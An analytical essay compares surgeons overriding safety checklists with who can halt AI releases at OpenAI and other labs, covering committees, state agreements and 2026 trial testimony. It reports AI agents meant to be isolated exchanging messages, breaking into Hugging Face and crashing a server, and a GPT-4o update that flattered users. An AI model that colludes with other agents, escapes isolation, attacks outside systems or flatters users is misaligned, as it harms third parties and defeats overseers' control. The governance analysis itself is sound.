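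A senior person can resist a checklist without refusing it. In *Time-out* (2016), Berlinger and Dietz conclude that surgical leaders and teams who regard a checklist as a waste of time find ways around it, such as skipping steps. They draw on several studies of why checklists fail, including a 2015 study by Russ and colleagues of hospitals in England. Russ's team sorted the obstacles into those from the organisation, its working systems and the team itself, and researchers in Zambia later adapted this scheme for their own hospital.

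The Zambian study shows how junior staff can become less willing to insist on a checklist. In *Barriers and enablers to utilisation of the WHO surgical safety checklist*, Munthali, Pittalis and colleagues (2022) interviewed 16 members of surgical teams at the University Teaching Hospital in Lusaka. Junior staff said they were often the ones who suggested using the checklist. Sometimes the surgeon declined and the operation began without it. Some juniors were told they wanted to waste time, and became reluctant to suggest it again. One member of the support staff said that the varied responses of seniors had damaged their confidence, and that "we have even forgotten a lot" about using the checklist.

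Rank also affected training. A nurse taught the hospital's course on the checklist in 2015, and one interviewee said some surgeons skipped the course because they did not want to be taught by someone junior to them. Those surgeons then knew less about the checklist than the people asking them to follow it.

Van Zyl, van Wyk and Leech (2023) interviewed nine doctors and six nurses at one South African hospital for *The use of the World Health Organization Surgical Safety Checklist*. A trauma surgeon said that senior doctors skipped the checklist out of habit, and that junior nurses lacked the authority or knowledge to enforce it. An anaesthetist said that staff feared the surgeon would scream at them or insult them, so when told to put the patient on the table, they did so without stopping for the check. These accounts are more credible because they come from doctors, who had less reason than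 the nurses to complain about doctors' behaviour.

*Surgical Safety Checklist Implementation in a Tunisian University Hospital* (Aouicha, Tlili and colleagues, 2026) draws on 760 patient files from 19 months and interviews with 13 nurses in 2021. All 13 nurses described hierarchy as a major barrier. They felt responsible for starting the checklist but often powerless to finish it if the surgeon was impatient. One junior nurse said that when colleagues ignored another nurse trying to run it, "I just stay quiet."

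The files contained a checklist for 48% of planned operations but only 10% of emergencies, and for 47% of daytime operations but only 9% at night. The study counted forms, so the number of real conversations was probably lower. These gaps also support the doubt about the Dutch results, because the patients in most danger were the least likely to have a checklist in their files.

Hierarchy was not the only obstacle in these hospitals. In Lusaka, missing equipment delayed operations, and operating lists due to start at eight often began between half past nine and ten. Teams then skipped the checklist to catch up. In Tunisia, the nurses cited staff shortages. The interview studies are small, and people may find it easier to blame a rude surgeon than their own forgetfulness. But if the surgeon can cancel the pause whenever the team is behind schedule, the nurse can only advise, whatever the WHO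 manual says.

### Should the surgeon lead?

An obvious remedy is to put the surgeon in charge of the time-out. In all five countries Elam and colleagues covered, interviewees reported more resistance and weaker compliance when nurses led the checklist. One American surgeon took over the time-out for this reason, saying a surgeon could "make the whole room stop". Eleven of the 13 Tunisian nurses said compliance improved noticeably when senior surgeons supported and led the checklist.

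A surgeon who controls the pause also controls how long it lasts and who gets to speak. A nurse in New Zealand worried about a surgeon who races through the list while a nursing student in the corner sees something going wrong. The student would have to interrupt the most powerful person in the room, which is the difficulty a checklist is supposed to remove. The surgeon may not realise there is a problem. Berlinger and Dietz cite research in which surgeons rated their dealings with nurses more favourably than the nurses did.

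The Copenhagen videos give some support to both sides. Surgeons almost always led the time-out, which took place every time and got more of the staff's attention than the sign-out. But more than half of the time-out's items were not said aloud. Nurses and anaesthetic staff led most of the sign-ins and covered even fewer items, so having a nurse lead the time-out would not necessarily have made it more thorough.

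Some hospitals divide the job of leading the checklist. An anaesthetist in New Zealand described an arrangement in which the anaesthetist leads the sign-in, the surgeon leads the time-out and the nurse leads the sign-out, and thought this had made the whole team more engaged. A British surgeon also favoured sharing the job, arguing that everyone else becomes a passive observer when one person runs the entire checklist.

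Sharing the three pauses still leaves the surgeon in sole charge of the time-out, the last chance to prevent a wrong-side operation. It might be better to divide that pause too. The surgeon would tell everyone to stop, and a nurse would read the items and decide when the team had finished. The surgeon's authority would help get silence, but the surgeon couldn't declare the check complete. None of these studies tested this, though, and a nurse who fears the surgeon could still end the check too soon.

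### How an exception becomes routine

The first time a team skips a check, it usually has a reason, such as a bleeding patient or a surgical schedule running two hours late. The operation goes well, as most do, and the team learns that it can skip the check without visible harm. Next time a weaker reason is enough. Eventually nobody gives a reason, and new staff learn the shortened version as normal practice. This process is called the normalisation of deviance.

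Experience misleads people about the risk of skipping a checklist because serious errors are rare. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the chance of operating on the wrong site is 1 in 100,000 with a proper time-out and 1 in 10,000 without one. A surgeon who does 300 operations a year and skips every time-out still has about a 74% chance (0.9999^3,000) of going ten years without a wrong-site error.

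Roughly three in four such surgeons could therefore say truthfully, after a decade, that they had never needed the checklist. Yet 40 of them in the same health system would cause about 12 wrong-site operations over those ten years, compared with about one if they had all held the time-out. An individual surgeon's record is therefore a poor guide to whether the exception is safe. Someone has to add up the results across many surgeons, which requires honest records of who skipped which steps.

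When staff tick a box for a check they did not do, the checklist records become unreliable. Managers see nearly full compliance and have no reason to intervene. If an error does occur, anyone reviewing the file may conclude that the team followed the procedure and that the procedure failed.

Senior staff can also pass their disregard for the checklist on to trainees. A surgeon in New Zealand told Elam's team that some trainees had said they didn't need the checklist after watching senior surgeons dismiss it. In Tunisia, a nurse manager described the lack of consequences: "Nobody checks if we do it or not." Aouicha and colleagues found a checklist in 42.5% of files from the 15 months when the hospital was actively introducing it, with a peak of 60%. The average fell to 29.4% over the next four months. The decline can't be traced to any single cause, but several nurses had feared that old habits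 would return once the project's trainers and reminders were gone.

Staff sometimes accept the checklist after a serious error. An Australian anaesthetist recalled a surgical unit that took it up almost overnight after a senior surgeon was involved in what was effectively a wrong-site operation. A near miss could have the same effect without harming a patient. In the Tunisian hospital, a nurse running the sign-in asked a patient about allergies just as the team was about to give penicillin, and learned of a severe reaction that was not in the file. After that, a senior nurse said, everyone understood why the nurses insisted. But an anaesthetist in New Zealand complained that hospitals tend not to talk about such catches, because they would have to admit how close they came to a mistake.

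### What Michigan changed besides the checklist

The Keystone ICU Project, led by the intensive-care doctor Peter Pronovost, reduced infections from central lines (tubes that doctors insert into a large vein) in Michigan intensive care units. Many people credited a simple checklist. Berlinger and Dietz report that the sociologists Charles Bosk and Mary Dixon-Woods, who studied the project with Pronovost, saw the checklists as a product of a wider change in how the units worked, not its cause.

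Clinicians in the participating units developed the checklists themselves. The project also persuaded staff to see infections as harm they could prevent through their own behaviour, rather than as an unavoidable part of intensive care. Teams from different hospitals met and compared their findings, which made it harder for any one unit to believe that its infections were inevitable.

The units also gave nurses the authority to halt an unsafe procedure. A nurse in Michigan who stopped a doctor was therefore doing a job the hospital had given her, while a nurse in Lusaka who insisted on the checklist was opposing the surgeon on her own. Clinical and administrative leaders backed the Michigan project, so a doctor who objected would have had to take the matter up with them.

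That backing can be hard to provide when the doctor who objects brings in a lot of money. A nurse at a private hospital in Australia told Elam's team that the hospital treated the surgeon as its customer and could not really make a surgeon stop and listen. But a British anaesthetist worked under a chief executive who had removed the hospital's biggest earner because of a problem. Staff who have seen that happen can reasonably expect support when they stop a profitable surgeon.

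Michigan's units also had to report and share data. Infections occur often enough to count, and staff could see from a falling number that the extra steps were worth the trouble. Leaders could also check that number, not just the ticks on a form. Surgical teams often lack this kind of information. Of the 51 people in Elam's interviews, 39 said their hospital audited its use of the checklist, but only 19 said they received feedback on how they were doing.

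These changes all happened at the same time, so we can't tell from the project how much the nurses' authority contributed by itself. Bosk and Dixon-Woods also worked out their explanation after the project had succeeded, when reasons for success are easier to find. Still, the contrast with the Tunisian hospital is suggestive. That hospital gave its staff training, posters and visits from the research team, but it had no formal policy on the checklist and no penalty for skipping it, and its nurses still could not make a surgeon wait.

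## Who at an AI lab can refuse a release?

The Tunisian nurses could start a safety check but could not make a surgeon finish it. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group (SAG) is similarly limited. It can find that a model's safeguards are too weak, but OpenAI's leadership can "approve or reject" its recommendations. Inside OpenAI, the formal power to overrule leadership belongs to the board of the nonprofit that controls the company, and mainly to the board's Safety and Security Committee (SSC).

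### From a test result to a decision

Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a model reaches the High threshold for biology if it could help someone with basic scientific training make a known biological weapon. If automated tests suggest that a new model could do this, the Safety Advisory Group (SAG) reads the results and can conclude that the model has crossed the threshold, that it has not, or that the group needs more evidence.

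If the model has crossed the threshold, staff describe in the Safeguards Report how someone could cause the harm, how well each safeguard works and how much risk remains. The SAG also considers the risk that other companies' models already create. It can recommend release, ask for more tests of the safeguards, or find them insufficient and suggest stronger ones or a narrower release. Its recommendation goes to the chief executive or their designee.

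If leadership rejects the SAG's advice, the SSC can review the decision, but leadership has no stated duty to refer each rejected recommendation to the committee.

OpenAI describes the SAG's members as leaders from different parts of the company, so the authority gradient should be gentler than the one between a nurse and a surgeon. But such a group could include people whose own teams are waiting for the launch. The SAG probably has the most influence well before a release, because it approves the company's threat models, which describe how a model could cause severe harm. The threat models determine what the tests look for, and the SAG can settle them before anyone has announced a launch date.

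OpenAI's legal compliance document, the Frontier Governance Framework, sounds stricter. Under it, OpenAI will not deploy a model without further safeguards if the remaining risk is above an acceptable level. But it refers readers to the Preparedness Framework for details of who governs deployment, and that framework leaves the decision to the chief executive. In the European Union, the legal provider of the models is a subsidiary, OpenAI Ireland Limited, whose directors oversee the most serious risks. The Frontier Governance Framework does not mention any power for them to halt a release.

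### How the committee got the power to stop a launch

When OpenAI (2024) set up the SSC, the committee could only make recommendations to the full board. Sam Altman, the chief executive, was one of the four directors leading it, so he was helping to advise the board on safety decisions about projects he ran.

In September 2024, Altman left OpenAI's safety committee, and Zico Kolter, who directs the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, became its chair. Fortune (2024) reported that the committee could now supervise safety evaluations and delay a launch until OpenAI had dealt with any concerns it raised.

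By November 2025 the committee had four members. Kolter told the Associated Press that its work covered "the entire swath of safety and security issues", not only existential dangers (Fortune, 2025). The committee could, for example, stop a chatbot whose design might damage users' mental health. The SAG's process under the Preparedness Framework covers harm on the scale of thousands of deaths, so the committee can object to a model that the SAG has no reason to hold back.

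### What OpenAI promised Delaware and California

In October 2025 OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public mission, controlled by OpenAI's nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation. OpenAI had first proposed to end the nonprofit's oversight of the business, but dropped that plan after pressure from the attorneys general of Delaware and California, who supervise charities in their states. Under Delaware law, the attorney general represents the people a nonprofit is supposed to benefit, which in OpenAI's case means all of humanity.

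Both attorneys general agreed not to oppose the reorganisation in return for commitments from OpenAI. The most important one for releases lets the SSC require safeguards, "up to and including halting the release" of a model, even if the model is below the risk thresholds at which the company's own rules would stop it. This commitment appears in both the memorandum that OpenAI signed with the California Attorney General (2025) and the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025).

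The SSC's power to refuse a release does not depend on the High threshold, and this protects the committee against two of the easier kinds of override. An executive might persuade the SAG that a model falls just short of High, or OpenAI might loosen the definition of High, but the SSC could still refuse the release. California must also receive advance notice of any material change to the committee's authority.

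The agreements are less clear about what the SSC can do before a release. It oversees safety practices in "model development and deployment", which should include training and internal use, but the strongest measure the agreements name is halting a release. The committee may also be able to stop a training run, or order staff to switch off a model that only employees use, but that depends on how broadly OpenAI reads the rest of the text.

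The SSC can halt a release, but nothing in the agreements lets it order one that the chief executive has refused. The full board has broader power, because the Preparedness Framework says it may "reverse a decision" and does not limit this to decisions to go ahead. OpenAI therefore does not have a complete one-way veto, a rule under which superiors may add a refusal but not reverse one.

### Keeping money out of the decision

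On safety and security issues, the directors of OpenAI's for-profit company may consider only OpenAI's mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity, not shareholders' financial interests. Directors of an ordinary company normally have to consider the cost of delaying a product, and investors could complain if they ignored it. An OpenAI director who votes for a delay on safety grounds has a legal answer to such complaints.

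The rule covers the company's directors and the members of the SSC. The agreements do not expressly apply it to an executive who makes a release decision below board level. Altman is both a director and the chief executive, and it is unclear from the text whether the rule binds him when he approves a launch as chief executive. If it does not, shareholders' interests can still influence the first decision, leaving the directors to correct it afterwards.

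It is also unclear which decisions count as safety and security issues. Even a seemingly commercial decision, such as setting a launch date, becomes a safety matter if testing will not be finished by then. Not For Private Gain (2026), a report by advocates at Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology and at Encode AI, pointed out in September 2026 that OpenAI had not published its interpretation. A narrower interpretation would make the rule less restrictive.

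Even a director who follows the rule can find reasons to release a model quickly. The director could argue that people need it to defend their computers, or that a less careful rival will otherwise lead the field. Both arguments concern the mission and may be right. But a quick release would also serve the shareholders' interests, so an outsider will rarely be able to tell whether the mission or those interests persuaded the director.

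### Approval or veto?

The California memorandum gives the SSC "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security, and a contract between the nonprofit and the company is supposed to secure that right. If it is an approval right, the company cannot release a model until the committee approves, but if it is really a veto, the company can go ahead unless the committee objects.

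OpenAI has not published the contract, and the public evidence is mixed. The Preparedness Framework gives leadership "all final decisions" on deployment. But Сизов (2026) reports in *OpenAI додає до своєї ради директорів відомого борця зі штучним інтелектом* that the SSC has the final say on whether OpenAI releases new models such as Astra. Not For Private Gain reports that Kolter testified in May 2026, during Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman, that the SSC had twice formally requested a delay. Other releases had slipped because the committee wanted more data "prior to final review". That phrase suggests that OpenAI brings at least some models to the committee and waits for it to finish its review, which is closer to an approval right.

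The framework dates from April 2025, before the reorganisation, and OpenAI had not updated it by September 2026. An employee who read it then to find out who could stop a launch would have learned that the board could reverse a decision, but not that the SSC could halt a model that met every threshold. Staff are less likely to take a concern to a committee if they don't know what it can do.

### Part-time directors and a full-time company

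The SSC's members are part-time directors with other jobs. They oversee a company whose staff run evaluations every day and may need a decision within hours. Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the nonprofit employed anyone to help them oversee the company. The nonprofit had made its first full-time hires in March 2026, mostly for grant-making and general operations, and it had no chief executive of its own.

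The committee may have help that has not been made public, such as staff borrowed from the company. The report also comes from critics who had opposed the reorganisation and call it "a major loss for the public", although they credit OpenAI with keeping several of its promises, including the SSC's power to halt releases. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, gave their concern about staff some support when he testified at the same trial that the company is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and described the nonprofit as a grant-making organisation. He was answering a question about research staff, so the remark may reveal little about the SSC, but it is an odd description of the body that is supposed to check the company's work.

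If the SSC borrowed staff from the lab, they would have good reason to soften their briefings because they would soon return to their usual managers. The committee needs at least a few people who can read an evaluation and say it is inadequate without worrying about their next promotion.

The California memorandum obliges the company to give the nonprofit, without charge, the staff, research and access to the company's models that it reasonably requires. If the two disagree about what is reasonable, the nonprofit's board decides. A shortage of staff at the nonprofit would therefore suggest that its board has not asked for more.

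### Two boards with nearly the same members

The board may not have asked because its members also run the company. Before the September 2026 appointment, the nonprofit had ten directors, and all except Kolter also sat on the company's board. A director could approve a launch plan at one meeting and have to decide at another whether to stop it.

The overlap has some value, because directors who attend the company's meetings know more about its plans than outsiders would. A board of outsiders might depend even more on what executives chose to tell it. But people find it hard to review their own decisions. The agreements require directors who sit on both boards to take annual training in their separate duties. The company's own chief compliance officer and outside lawyers provide this training.

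Business relationships add to the problem. Not For Private Gain counted six of the ten directors as having commercial ties to OpenAI or its market. Taylor runs a company that builds chatbots on OpenAI's models, and Adam D'Angelo runs Quora, a major customer. In July 2026, ahead of a possible stock market listing in 2027, OpenAI added David Vélez of Nubank and Robin Vince of BNY to both boards, according to Dina's *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms* (2026). Both companies are OpenAI customers. A customer could want OpenAI to be careful, because a dangerous model would hurt its business too, but it could also want the newest model as soon as possible.

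A majority of the company's directors must be independent, but the board decides who qualifies. Altman was the only director who worked for OpenAI, so the board could easily satisfy a narrow definition of independence.

### What Paul Christiano's appointment changed

Shortly after Not For Private Gain completed its report, the OpenAI Foundation appointed the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano to its board and to the SSC. Christiano led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 and later founded the nonprofit Alignment Research Center. He is only a non-voting observer on the company's board.

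The agreements had given OpenAI a year to have a second director, besides Kolter, who served only on the nonprofit's board. Christiano's appointment meets Delaware's version of this promise. California's version has the same purpose but refers to a "current" nonprofit director, which on a strict reading could mean someone already on the board in 2025.

Christiano (2026), in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, put the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI at roughly 4% in the following year and 15% in three years. He did not think the industry, OpenAI included, was on track to reduce this risk to an acceptable level. He also wrote that he was neither endorsing nor criticising OpenAI's practices by joining, and that outsiders should judge AI developers by behaviour they can verify. The committee now has a member who can challenge a technical argument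 in detail and has already disagreed with the company in public.

However, one appointment does not give the SSC independent control. If nobody has left since November 2025, the committee has five members, and the three besides Kolter and Christiano also sit on the company's board. If the committee decides by simple majority, those three could outvote the other two, though they would still be required to ignore shareholders' interests when voting.

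Christiano also kept a second job, a problem typical of part-time directors. He is a senior technical adviser at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government body that evaluates advanced models. To avoid a conflict of interest with his role on OpenAI's committee, he will stay out of all OpenAI matters and all model evaluations at the center, so the government can no longer use his expertise to evaluate any company's models.

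Kolter and Christiano could also lose their places on the committee. The agreements made Kolter the first chair but do not protect him from replacement, and a board normally chooses the members of its own committees. After Christiano joined, nine of the nonprofit's eleven directors were also directors of the company. California would get advance notice of a change to the SSC's authority, but replacing a member may not count as such a change.

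### What the committee gets to know

The chair of the SSC may attend every meeting of the company's board and its committees. He receives everything the company regularly sends its directors, along with any further information they get about safety and security. He has no stated right to be told automatically about a problem that executives have kept from the board. The SSC can demand a report from leadership, but it won't know to ask unless it already suspects a problem.

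The attack on Hugging Face shows how much can happen before directors would normally hear of it. According to Not For Private Gain, OpenAI staff noticed in May 2026 that AI agents meant to be isolated from one another were exchanging messages. On June 27 staff linked suspicious activity to a cybersecurity evaluation but advised that stopping it "was not required". The agents crashed an internal server on July 4, and OpenAI repaired it and restarted the evaluations three days later. The public learned of OpenAI's role on July 21.

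Each choice to continue the evaluations was a safety decision, and none of them was a release. OpenAI has said that the SSC will oversee its investigation, but it has not disclosed whether anyone told the committee about the earlier warnings. If nobody did, its members had no opportunity to object, which would call for better reporting. If the members were told and did not stop the evaluations, the committee would need different directors.

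The attorneys general are another outside check. Senior people from the company must be available to meet California's office every quarter, and a court in San Francisco can settle disputes over the memorandum. But neither agreement gives a state the right to approve a model, and with quarterly meetings, officials will hear about most launches after the company has decided on them.

### Who decides at the other labs

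*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists accountability, through internal and external oversight, among the elements that labs' safety policies share, but the companies arrange it quite differently. The descriptions below reflect policies published in 2025. Labs revise them often, so some details may have changed.

Anthropic gave release decisions to its chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out its safety policy. The process included the officer's approval, so one employee had a way to refuse. Before a release that depended on this judgment, the two had to share their decision and the evidence with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members had no financial stake in Anthropic. Neither the board nor the trust had to approve the decision. The trust had indirect influence because it could elect a majority of the directors,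 who could replace the chief executive.

When a model reached one of Google DeepMind's critical capability levels, an internal governance body had to judge its safety case adequate before the company could make the model generally available. A safety case is a structured argument that a model is safe enough. At Microsoft, the executives responsible for AI governance, or their delegates, made the final decision after receiving a recommendation. Meta left the decision to a leadership team, which could approve a model, ask for more tests or require more safeguards. Elon Musk's xAI planned to name an owner for each risk but published much less about who approves a release.

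| Lab | Who advises | Who decides | Who can veto | Who can remove the vetoer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | SAG | Chief executive or designee | SSC; the nonprofit's board | The nonprofit's board, for SSC members |
| Anthropic (2025) | Staff and outside experts | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Responsible Scaling Officer, by withholding approval | Company management, presumably |
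| Google DeepMind (2025) | Safety staff | Internal governance body | The same body | Company management, presumably |
| Microsoft (2025) | Staff who assess the model | Executives responsible for AI governance | No separate body named | Not applicable |
| Meta (2025) | Research, product and specialist reviewers | Leadership team | No separate body named | Not applicable |
| xAI (2025) | Risk owners | Not clearly stated | No separate body named | Not applicable |

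OpenAI's arrangement is the strongest of the six on paper, because it is the only one in the table that lets bodies outside management, the SSC and the nonprofit's board, stop a particular release. Boards elsewhere can dismiss a chief executive, but directors will hesitate to do something so drastic to delay a model by two weeks. A power to refuse one launch is easier to use because it doesn't require dismissing anyone.

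### Scoring the written rules

*Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) compares companies more systematically. It assesses the frameworks of twelve companies against 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover how a company identifies, analyses, evaluates and treats risks, and how it governs this process. The governance criteria include board oversight, internal audit and risk culture.

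Detailed criteria make it harder for a company to get credit for a vague promise of "oversight", and new laws increasingly rely on these frameworks to hold companies to account. But the overall score depends on how the criteria are weighted, so a company with excellent tests and weak governance could score about the same as one with weak tests and excellent governance. The governance score matters most for senior override, because good tests do not help if an executive can ignore the results.

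A score for a framework also measures only what the company wrote in it. A scorer could easily miss OpenAI's most important check, because the SSC's power to halt a model below the thresholds appears in the agreements with the two states and not in the Preparedness Framework. A scorer could also give full marks for a board committee without knowing whether it has any staff. Risk culture is even harder to judge from a document, much as a completed surgical checklist doesn't show whether the team was listening.

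## What happened when releases came under pressure?

The evidence of how AI companies behave when a launch is due and reviewers want more time comes from former employees, reporters, the companies' own announcements and the *Musk v. Altman* trial, rather than from safety frameworks. Several of OpenAI's current and former leaders testified under oath at the trial in 2026. Most of the evidence concerns OpenAI, but this doesn't show that OpenAI is the worst offender, because the lawsuit revealed far more about its safety reviews than about any other company's.

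### The test in India

In 2022 Microsoft tested a new version of its Bing search engine in India. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told The New York Times in June 2024 that Microsoft had done this without approval from the Deployment Safety Board (DSB). A Microsoft spokesman at first denied that the test had used any OpenAI model. After the article appeared, he said that Bing had run a small test with an early version of GPT-4, and that the board had not reviewed the test beforehand.

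The correction is better evidence than the accusation because Microsoft had nothing to gain from it. The DSB had no chance to refuse, but the correction doesn't explain who made the decision or whether that person had thought about the board. Someone may have assumed that a small test didn't count as a deployment, in effect exempting it without asking anyone.

OpenAI's directors had reason to worry that information was not reaching them. TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope* counts the Indian deployment among the red flags that led the nonprofit's board to briefly fire Sam Altman in November 2023. Shivon Zilis, a former director, testified that the board had also "voiced extreme concern" that ChatGPT was released without any communication with them, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,'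 distrust* (2026). Zilis works for one of Musk's companies and is the mother of four of his children, so she was not a neutral witness.

### Did the lawyers exempt GPT-4 Turbo?

The most serious allegation at the trial came from Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer. She said in a video deposition that Altman had told her the legal department had decided a new model did not need to go through the DSB. Futurism's *Under Oath* reported that she answered "no" when asked whether she thought he was telling the truth. Murati had checked with Jason Kwon, the company's top lawyer, and found that his account did not match Altman's, according to Shopifreaks' *Former OpenAI CTO Mira Murati testifies under oath* (2026). *Ex-OpenAI CTO Mira Murati Testifies About Sam Altman Allegedly Lying to Her* notes that The New Yorker has identified the model as GPT-4 Turbo.

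If Murati is right, this was an attempt to declare a case exempt, and an unusually effective one. A technology chief can argue with a chief executive about whether a model is dangerous, but is much less able to dispute what a rule covers if the lawyers have apparently settled the question. Murati could easily check the claim by asking Kwon. Someone more junior might not have felt able to question the chief executive's word, or might not have had access to the company's top lawyer.

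According to the Piedmont Exedra, Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, contended that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review. That goes further than Murati's reported answers, which concern what Altman told her and do not establish that the model skipped the board. Her conversation with Kwon could have led to a review that would otherwise not have happened.

Molo put his version to David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School whom Musk's side had hired as an expert on nonprofit governance. Schizer said that a board could not accept such conduct even if the model turned out to be safe. He was assuming that Molo's facts were correct, so his answer isn't evidence for them. But his principle is sound, and it also applies to surgery, where skipping the time-out is unacceptable even if the surgeon operates on the correct side.

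Altman's answers were more general. According to KTVU's *Live updates*, Molo asked him whether he was completely trustworthy, and he replied, "I believe so." He said he had not been trying to deceive the board and felt bad about what he called misunderstandings. Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* quotes him calling himself an honest and trustworthy businessperson. He doesn't address the conversation about the legal department in either account. He might have misunderstood something Kwon said, although Murati evidently didn't think so.

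Murati may be biased against Altman, since she runs a competing AI company and said he had undermined her in her job. But she also testified that she had wanted him to remain chief executive in 2023 and had pressed the directors to justify his removal more fully. She probably would have left that out if she had only wanted to damage him.

On May 18, 2026, the jury took less than two hours to find that Musk had brought his claims too late. Its role was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted the finding and dismissed the claims. Musk said he would appeal. Because the claims were dismissed as late, the court did not need to decide whether Altman had misled Murati. Her account remains sworn testimony about a private conversation, partly supported by her check with Kwon.

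### One week to test GPT-4o

OpenAI's leaders set a May 2024 launch date for the model GPT-4o. The launch was the company's first big chance to apply its new preparedness process, which required staff to test for catastrophic risks and give the results to the Safety Advisory Group (SAG) before release. Before testing began, OpenAI invited employees to a party celebrating the model. Staff then did the tests in a single week, and three people familiar with the matter told The Washington Post (in an article carried by the Sun Journal) that members of the safety team had felt pressured to rush.

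OpenAI disputes part of this account. A spokesperson said the company "didn't cut corners", but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful and promised more time in future. An anonymous member of the preparedness team thought a week had been enough to complete the tests, but admitted that the schedule had been "squeezed". The dispute is mainly about whether the rush mattered, since both sides give similar accounts of what happened.

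The team had prepared for the pressure by holding practice runs in the weeks before the launch and booking human evaluators in several cities, at a cost of hundreds of thousands of dollars. In April the team member had also agreed with Murati and other leaders that if the tests turned up anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested.

The fallback was a good idea because it made objecting much easier. A reviewer who found a problem would only have had to change which version went out, not cancel the launch. But it worked best for a clear and alarming result, because an ambiguous one would have called for more tests, and there was no time for those. The team also warned the SAG, before the group knew anything about the risks, that it would have limited time to study the results.

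Employees expected GPT-4o to pass, and nothing in the report suggests that it should have failed. The case is therefore evidence that leaders cut the time for review, not that the release was dangerous. Similarly, surgical teams in Lusaka that had started late skipped the checklist to catch up. In both places, a tight schedule could weaken the check without anyone having to argue against it. Jan Leike, who led another safety team, resigned days after the launch and wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", a criticism of the company's culture more than of these tests.

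### Doubts that did not stop a launch

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT flatter its users and agree with them too readily. OpenAI later acknowledged that some expert testers had said before the release that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. The company went ahead because its other evaluations and a trial with a small number of users looked good. It began withdrawing the update within days and called the decision to launch a mistake.

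OpenAI rejected its reviewers' advice in this case, and the evidence is strong because the company admitted it. But the advice was vague, like the hints in the Ontario delivery-room simulations. The testers had only an impression that something was "slightly off", while the case for launching was backed by numbers, and OpenAI had no specific test for flattery that could have measured the problem. Leaders who would have taken a failed test seriously may not have realised that the testers' impression was the closest thing to one they would get.

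In March 2023, Google was hurrying to launch its chatbot Bard. The New York Times reported that two employees whose job was to review AI products recommended against the release because the chatbot could make inaccurate and dangerous statements. According to the paper's sources, their director, Jen Gennai, removed the recommendation from their document and played down the risks. Gennai said she had corrected inaccurate assumptions and added risks for consideration. Google released Bard that month and described it as an experiment.

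A director is entitled to disagree with her staff, and Gennai may have been right about the assumptions. But the executives above her needed to know that two reviewers had wanted to stop the launch. If they read only the revised document, they could have approved Bard without deciding to reject that advice. Keeping the reviewers' original recommendation alongside Gennai's view would have avoided this problem.

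### Two delays and no pushback

Zico Kolter testified that there had been no pushback on the two delays the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) had formally requested, according to Not For Private Gain. His testimony is valuable because he was under oath and knew the facts at first hand. He also said that, in his experience, OpenAI had not put profit ahead of safety.

But OpenAI's side called him as a witness, and he was describing how well his own committee worked. He joined the board in August 2024, too late to have seen the DSB disputes or the GPT-4o tests from inside. The public doesn't know which two models the committee delayed, for how long, or what worried it.

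"No pushback" can also mean different things. Altman might have badly wanted to launch and accepted the delay because the committee had the right to ask for it, which would be good evidence that the committee can restrain the chief executive. Or the model might have been running late anyway, so another week made no difference to anyone, and we would learn very little from his agreement. Similarly, a surgeon who agrees to stop for a checklist on a quiet afternoon hasn't shown what will happen when three patients are waiting.

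The committee may have most of its influence through the requests for data that delayed other models. Executives will find it hard to ignore a request from a committee that can halt a release, and they can comply without appearing to have lost an argument.

### The first training pause

On the night of August 6, 2026, OpenAI concluded that its forthcoming model Astra might have reached the Critical threshold for cyber capability, at which the Preparedness Framework requires a halt. The next day, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it was pausing internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security controls.

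In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on August 18, OpenAI disclosed a broader slowdown. It had stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment, and its largest planned run was still on hold. The company said the work had been very costly and had delayed its research. These are the company's own statements, but several are specific enough that a former employee could contradict them if they were false.

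The rule does not seem to have caused the whole pause. *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (Kahn, 2026) reports that OpenAI said it had stopped training in late July. That was after its models had broken into Hugging Face but before the company had concluded that Astra might be Critical. The framework could not yet have required a halt because of Astra, so OpenAI's leaders must have had another reason to begin one. The obvious candidate is the Hugging Face attack, although the company told reporters that its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction" to that incident specifically.

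The framework called for a halt until OpenAI had specified its safeguards, but the company was specifying them as it went along. Some Astra training and evaluation continued in environments that met the new requirements, while many other tasks waited. This could be a reasonable way to apply the rule, because safety researchers need to run a model to study it. But Not For Private Gain complained that OpenAI was improvising standards it had promised to write before any model reached Critical.

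The pause did not keep OpenAI out of the market for long. OpenAI restarted its largest training run on August 28, formally designated Astra as Critical on September 1, in *Path to Astra* (2026), and released GPT-6 Astra on September 3. That was less than four weeks after the first warning, and in the same week Anthropic, Meta and Google also announced updates to their leading models, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). The quick release doesn't show that the safeguards were inadequate, since OpenAI had put a lot of engineering into them.

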